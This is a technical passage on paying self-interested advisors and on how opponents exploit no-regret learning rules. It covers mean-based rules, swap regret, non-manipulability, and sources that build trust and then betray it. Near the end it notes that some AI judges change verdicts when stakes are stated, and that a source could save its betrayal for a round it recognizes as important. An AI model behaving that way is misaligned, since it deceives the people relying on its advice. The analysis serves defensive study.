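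### When a source has more at stake in the decision

All these payments are designed for sources that care only about what the chooser pays them, but many sources have other interests. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention television weather forecasters who report a 25% chance of rain when the data suggest 5%, because viewers dislike unexpected rain. A proper scoring rule wouldn't change this unless the score mattered more to the forecasters than pleasing viewers did.

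In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier considers a division head whose forecast of demand will determine whether her company develops a new product. She gains influence if the company develops it, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The company may still need her forecast, because the people who know most about a decision are often the ones it affects.

Boutilier proposes paying the source by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever the source gains from the decision itself. Suppose the hospital's consultant will get a £50,000 commission if the hospital adopts plan C. If the hospital knows this, it can deduct £50,000 from his fee whenever it adopts that plan. The deduction cancels the commission, so only the score influences his report.

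The deduction has to match the source's actual interest. If the chooser knows that interest only roughly, Boutilier proves limits on how much the source can gain by lying, how far it will misreport, and how much the chooser can lose. The limits are tighter if the scoring rule penalizes errors more heavily near the forecasts at which the decision would change.

Payment in shares has a similar limit. If the hospital pays the consultant £1,000 per point of the chosen plan's true value, he gets £7,000 for recommending plan B and £53,000 for recommending plan C, including the commission. He will prefer plan B only if the hospital pays more than £12,500 per point, or more than £87,500 in total. If the hospital pays £$k$ per point and his outside interest is worth at most £50,000, he will never recommend a plan that is more than $50{,}000/k$ points worse than the best one. But the consultant has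 kept his commission secret, so the hospital doesn't know what to deduct or how large a share would be enough.

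## How a known learning rule can be exploited

Over many decisions, the hospital could learn from the results whether to follow the consultant's advice, even if it never found out about his commission. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 learn this way, but anyone who knows the rule and the past results can calculate the probabilities of the next choice. An opponent can profit from this without falsifying any feedback, even while the chooser's regret stays low.

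### Rules that follow the best record

A *mean-based* rule nearly always chooses an option whose average payoff so far is the best or close to it. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) define this using a small number $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. If one option's total payoff so far is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, a mean-based rule chooses the weaker option with probability at most $\gamma$.

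Under full feedback, following the leader is mean-based, because it never takes an option that is behind. Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, because its weights depend only on the totals. An option $d$ points behind the leader has $e^{-\eta d}$ times the leader's weight, so the rule takes it with at most that probability. With ten options, 10,000 rounds and the usual learning rate of 0.043, an option 107 points behind has at most a 1% chance of being taken, so $\gamma$ is just over 1%. For a million rounds, $\gamma$ is about 0.15%.

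EXP3 receives only the payoffs of the options it takes, but its estimated totals are right on average. If every option keeps a small minimum probability of being chosen, the estimates are usually close enough to the true totals for the same argument to work. In *Mean-Based Algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) prove this for a version of EXP3 that doesn't need the number of rounds in advance. Its $\gamma$ shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ rounds. They also prove that under bandit feedback no rule's $\gamma$ can shrink faster than $t^{-1/2}$.

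### Building a record and then switching

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a game from Deng and colleagues to explain how to exploit such a rule. In each round the opponent plays Up or Down, and the chooser takes Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the chooser's second. The 0.1 could be any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
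|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Down while the chooser takes Right. But if the opponent always plays Down, the chooser learns to take Middle, and the opponent loses 2 per round.

Suppose the opponent commits to playing Up with a fixed probability $p$, and the chooser learns the best reply.

- If $p$ is below 1/2, the chooser takes Middle and the opponent loses 2 per round.
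- If $p$ is between 1/2 and 10/11, the chooser takes Right and the opponent earns $2 - 4p$, which is never above 0.
- If $p$ is above 10/11, the chooser takes Left and the opponent earns 0.

The most it can earn from a fixed strategy is therefore 0. Economists call this the *Stackelberg value*, the best payoff a player can get by committing to a strategy before the other player responds.

The opponent can earn far more by playing Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000. In the table, the chooser always takes the option with the highest total and moves to Right when Left and Right tie.

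| Rounds | Opponent plays | Chooser takes | Totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Up | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Down | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Down | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

Middle is the best reply throughout the second half, but its losses from the first half keep its total below Right's until the last round. Multiplicative weights shifts its probabilities gradually, which reduces the opponent's earnings during the changes. With the standard learning rate for this game, the opponent still earns about 7,850.

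The same plan works against any mean-based rule, so the opponent doesn't need to know which one the chooser uses. Finding the best plan is harder. Deng and colleagues described this problem as steering the chooser's running totals along a path, but left open how to compute the best path. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that the problem can be computationally hard, but this gives the chooser little protection because a simple two-phase plan already works so well for the opponent.

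In a more realistic example, a seller in repeated auctions starts with low prices, and the buyer's algorithm learns that bidding high is profitable. When the seller raises prices, the algorithm keeps bidding high because the early bargains still count in its totals. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can take almost all the value of the trade from a mean-based buyer in this way.

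### The opponent's gain is not the chooser's loss

In the two-phase game, the chooser earns 0 in total. It would also have earned 0 by always taking Middle or always taking Right, and it would have lost 4,500 by always taking Left. Its regret is therefore zero, even though the opponent earns 9,000. With multiplicative weights, the regret is about 27.

Durmann and Kleber defend mean-based rules, arguing that an opponent can exploit them because they are predictable, and that this doesn't imply they perform badly. One of their versions of EXP3 is mean-based and has vanishing average regret. Not every mean-based rule has this property, since they also construct some whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

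The defence is fair, but regret is not the only way to measure the chooser's loss. An opponent restricted to fixed strategies could earn its best payoff of 0 either by always playing Up or by mixing Up and Down equally. The chooser would earn about 1,000 over the 10,000 rounds in the first case and 0 in the second. Switching therefore gains the opponent 9,000, while the chooser loses at most 1,000. In the auctions, the buyer loses almost everything it could have gained from the trade. Durmann and Kleber also mention repeated contracts and price competition, where both sides sometimes gain.

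Deng and colleagues prove that low regret prevents this kind of exploitation when the chooser has only two options, or when the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number, as with the transmitter and the jammer. In the second case, low regret guarantees the chooser almost as much as it could secure against any opponent, so the opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value.

### Swap regret

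A stricter standard than ordinary regret looks separately at the rounds in which the chooser took each option. *Swap regret* is the most the chooser could have gained by replacing each option, every time it took it, with some other option of its choice:

$$\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(f(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big],$$

where $f$ assigns a replacement to every option and may leave some unchanged. In the two-phase game, the chooser took Right in 4,500 rounds, and Middle would have paid 1 more in each of them. Its swap regret is 4,500, although its ordinary regret is zero.

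Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any rule with low regret into one with low swap regret.

1. Run a separate copy of the rule for each option. The copy for Right learns mainly from rounds in which the chooser is likely to take Right.
2. In each round, every copy proposes probabilities for all the options.
3. Choose the overall probabilities so that they reproduce themselves. If the chooser picks a copy with these probabilities and then follows its proposal, it takes each option with the same probabilities again.

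When the chooser moves to Right in the second half of the game, the copy for Right has almost no past results. That copy soon learns that Middle yields 1 and Right yields 0, so the chooser moves to Middle and the opponent starts losing 2 per round.

The same protection holds in other games. Suppose we group the rounds by the option the chooser took. If swap regret is low, the option in each group was nearly the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in that group. The opponent could have committed to that average behaviour from the start and received about the same response. It therefore can't have earned much more in any group than its Stackelberg value.

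An opponent can still gain a lot from a chooser with low swap regret. In another of Hartline's examples, the opponent earns 1 when the chooser takes option A and 0 when it takes option B, while the chooser earns slightly more from B. If the difference is 0.01 and the chooser takes A in 5,000 rounds, its swap regret is only 50, but the opponent has gained 5,000. Low swap regret removes the opponent's advantage in the long run, but this can take a long time when the chooser loses little by taking the worse option.

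Protection against exploitation also slows learning. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, Hartline bounds swap regret at about 960, compared with 107 for the ordinary regret of multiplicative weights. A chooser who faces no strategic opponent gains little from the protection.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, call a learning rule non-manipulable if no opponent can average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. In games where each side picks from a list of options, a rule is non-manipulable if and only if its swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

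The 2025 paper extends this to games with private information or several moves per round, such as auctions and bargaining. It introduces a measure, *profile swap regret*, and proves that a rule is non-manipulable in these games exactly when this measure grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The measure can be computationally hard to calculate for a given history, but the paper gives an efficient rule that keeps it low.

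### Several learners facing one opponent

These results cover one chooser and one opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) studies several choosers at once. One example is a marketplace where sellers use algorithms to set prices and the owner wants a larger share of their profits. The paper proves that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if every seller has low swap regret.

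The argument for one chooser fails because each seller's guarantee covers all the rounds in which that seller charged a given price, taken together, and not each combination of sellers' prices separately. An owner who keeps changing its behaviour may be able to produce combinations that no fixed strategy would, even though the sellers randomize independently.

Sellers who shared secret random numbers could act as a single chooser, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues found rules that protect the group without shared randomness. These rules require the sellers to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone.

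A rule that gives both joint protection and low regret is slow in large games, and in general this is unavoidable. A fast one would also give a fast way to approximate Nash equilibria, which is impossible under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Joint protection also requires every seller to follow the prescribed rule. In an extended version, a seller still has low swap regret if another seller stops cooperating.

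### Betrayal after earned trust

A source can also use the two-phase plan, giving good advice until the chooser trusts it and then bad advice. Suppose one source is right in all of the first 1,000 rounds, while each of its nine rivals is right 90% of the time. It then leads every rival by about 100 correct answers. If it is wrong in every later round, its lead shrinks by an average of 0.9 per round, so it keeps the best record for about 111 rounds, and a chooser who follows the source with the best record is wrong in all of them.

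Yet over the whole 1,111 rounds, each rival has also made about 111 mistakes, so the chooser's regret is zero apart from a few early rounds. Its swap regret is also about zero, because it followed the same source almost throughout and would have gained nothing by replacing that source with a rival. The source could have caused as many mistakes by being wrong at random 10% of the time, but betrayal lets it choose when they happen.

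The chooser could shorten the betrayal by counting only the last 100 rounds. The source would then lead by about 10 and lose its lead after about 10 wrong answers. But a shorter record makes it harder to tell good sources from lucky ones, and the source could regain trust within about 100 rounds.

A source can do slightly more damage by adjusting its lies to its current weight. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) models an honest source that is sometimes wrong and a malicious source that knows the right answers. The chooser uses multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, analyse a simple plan in which the malicious source lies when its share of the weight is high. When its share is low, it tells the truth until the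 honest source makes a mistake and the malicious source's share recovers.

Suppose the honest source is right 90% of the time, and each mistake halves a source's weight. If the malicious source lies when it holds half of the total weight and tells the truth when it holds a third, the chooser's average loss rises from 10% to 11.5%. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no plan can raise it above 19% in the long run. If the learning rate falls over time, the extra loss per round shrinks to zero. Over 10,000 rounds, the honest source then expects to make 1,000 mistakes, and the chooser expects to make at most about 118 more than that.

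### When one round matters more than the rest

The guarantee is much less reassuring when some rounds matter more than others. Suppose the tenth source is again right in 1,000 ordinary rounds, where a mistake loses the chooser 1 point, and then lies in a last round where a mistake loses 1,000. Compared with following a rival, following this source saves the chooser about 100 points in the ordinary rounds but loses an expected 900 more in the last one. The lie does more harm than the earlier honesty did good whenever a mistake in the last round loses more than about 111 points.

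Regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss in a round. For ten sources and 1,001 rounds, the bound for multiplicative weights is about 34 if no loss exceeds 1. If the loss in one round can reach 1,000 and the rest still cannot exceed 1, the bound is about 34,000, although the chooser can lose at most 2,000 in total.

The table compares three rules. The second uses the standard learning rate for losses of up to 1, and the third uses a rate 1,000 times lower to allow for the last round.

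| Rule | Expected loss in ordinary rounds | Chance of following the source in the last round | Expected last-round loss if it lies | Expected last-round loss if it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the best record | 2 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, standard rate | 18 | over 99.99% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, low rate | 90 | 10% | 191 | 90 |

Randomizing at the standard rate gives almost no protection, because after 1,000 good rounds the source has nearly all the weight. The low rate protects the chooser, but only because it ignores most of the evidence in the records. A chooser using the low rate loses about 178 more points than one who follows the best record if the source is honest, and about 721 fewer if the source lies. The low rate is therefore better on average only if the chance of betrayal is above about 20%.

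A chooser that can see the stakes in advance could use the records in ordinary rounds and treat the last round differently. If it believes the nine rivals are right 90% of the time, it can follow one of them and expect to lose 100 points. Following the tenth source has a larger expected loss if the chance of betrayal is above 10%. A chooser that uses probability matching responds less sharply to suspicion. If the chance of betrayal is 20%, it still follows the tenth source 80% of the time and expects to lose 180 points.

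Randomizing is more useful if a hostile party can learn the chooser's rule and then corrupt any one of the ten sources, as in the four-box example. A deterministic rule would then lose 1,000, while picking a source uniformly at random has an expected loss of at most about 190.

A source can save its betrayal for the most important round only if it can recognize that round. Some AI judges already change their verdicts when a prompt states the consequences. The chooser could hide the stakes or make ordinary rounds look important. A source waiting for an important round would then sometimes betray the chooser when little was at stake. Keeping separate records for important rounds would also help, but only if there had been enough such rounds to learn from.

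For yes-or-no questions, following the majority can work better than looking for the single best source. If the nine rivals make mistakes independently, their majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Following it would lead to about one mistake in the 1,000 ordinary rounds and an expected loss of about 1 in the last round. Weighted majority lacks this protection because by the last round the tenth source has far more weight than all its rivals combined. But if the rivals all make the same mistakes, their majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the expected loss in the last round is again 100.
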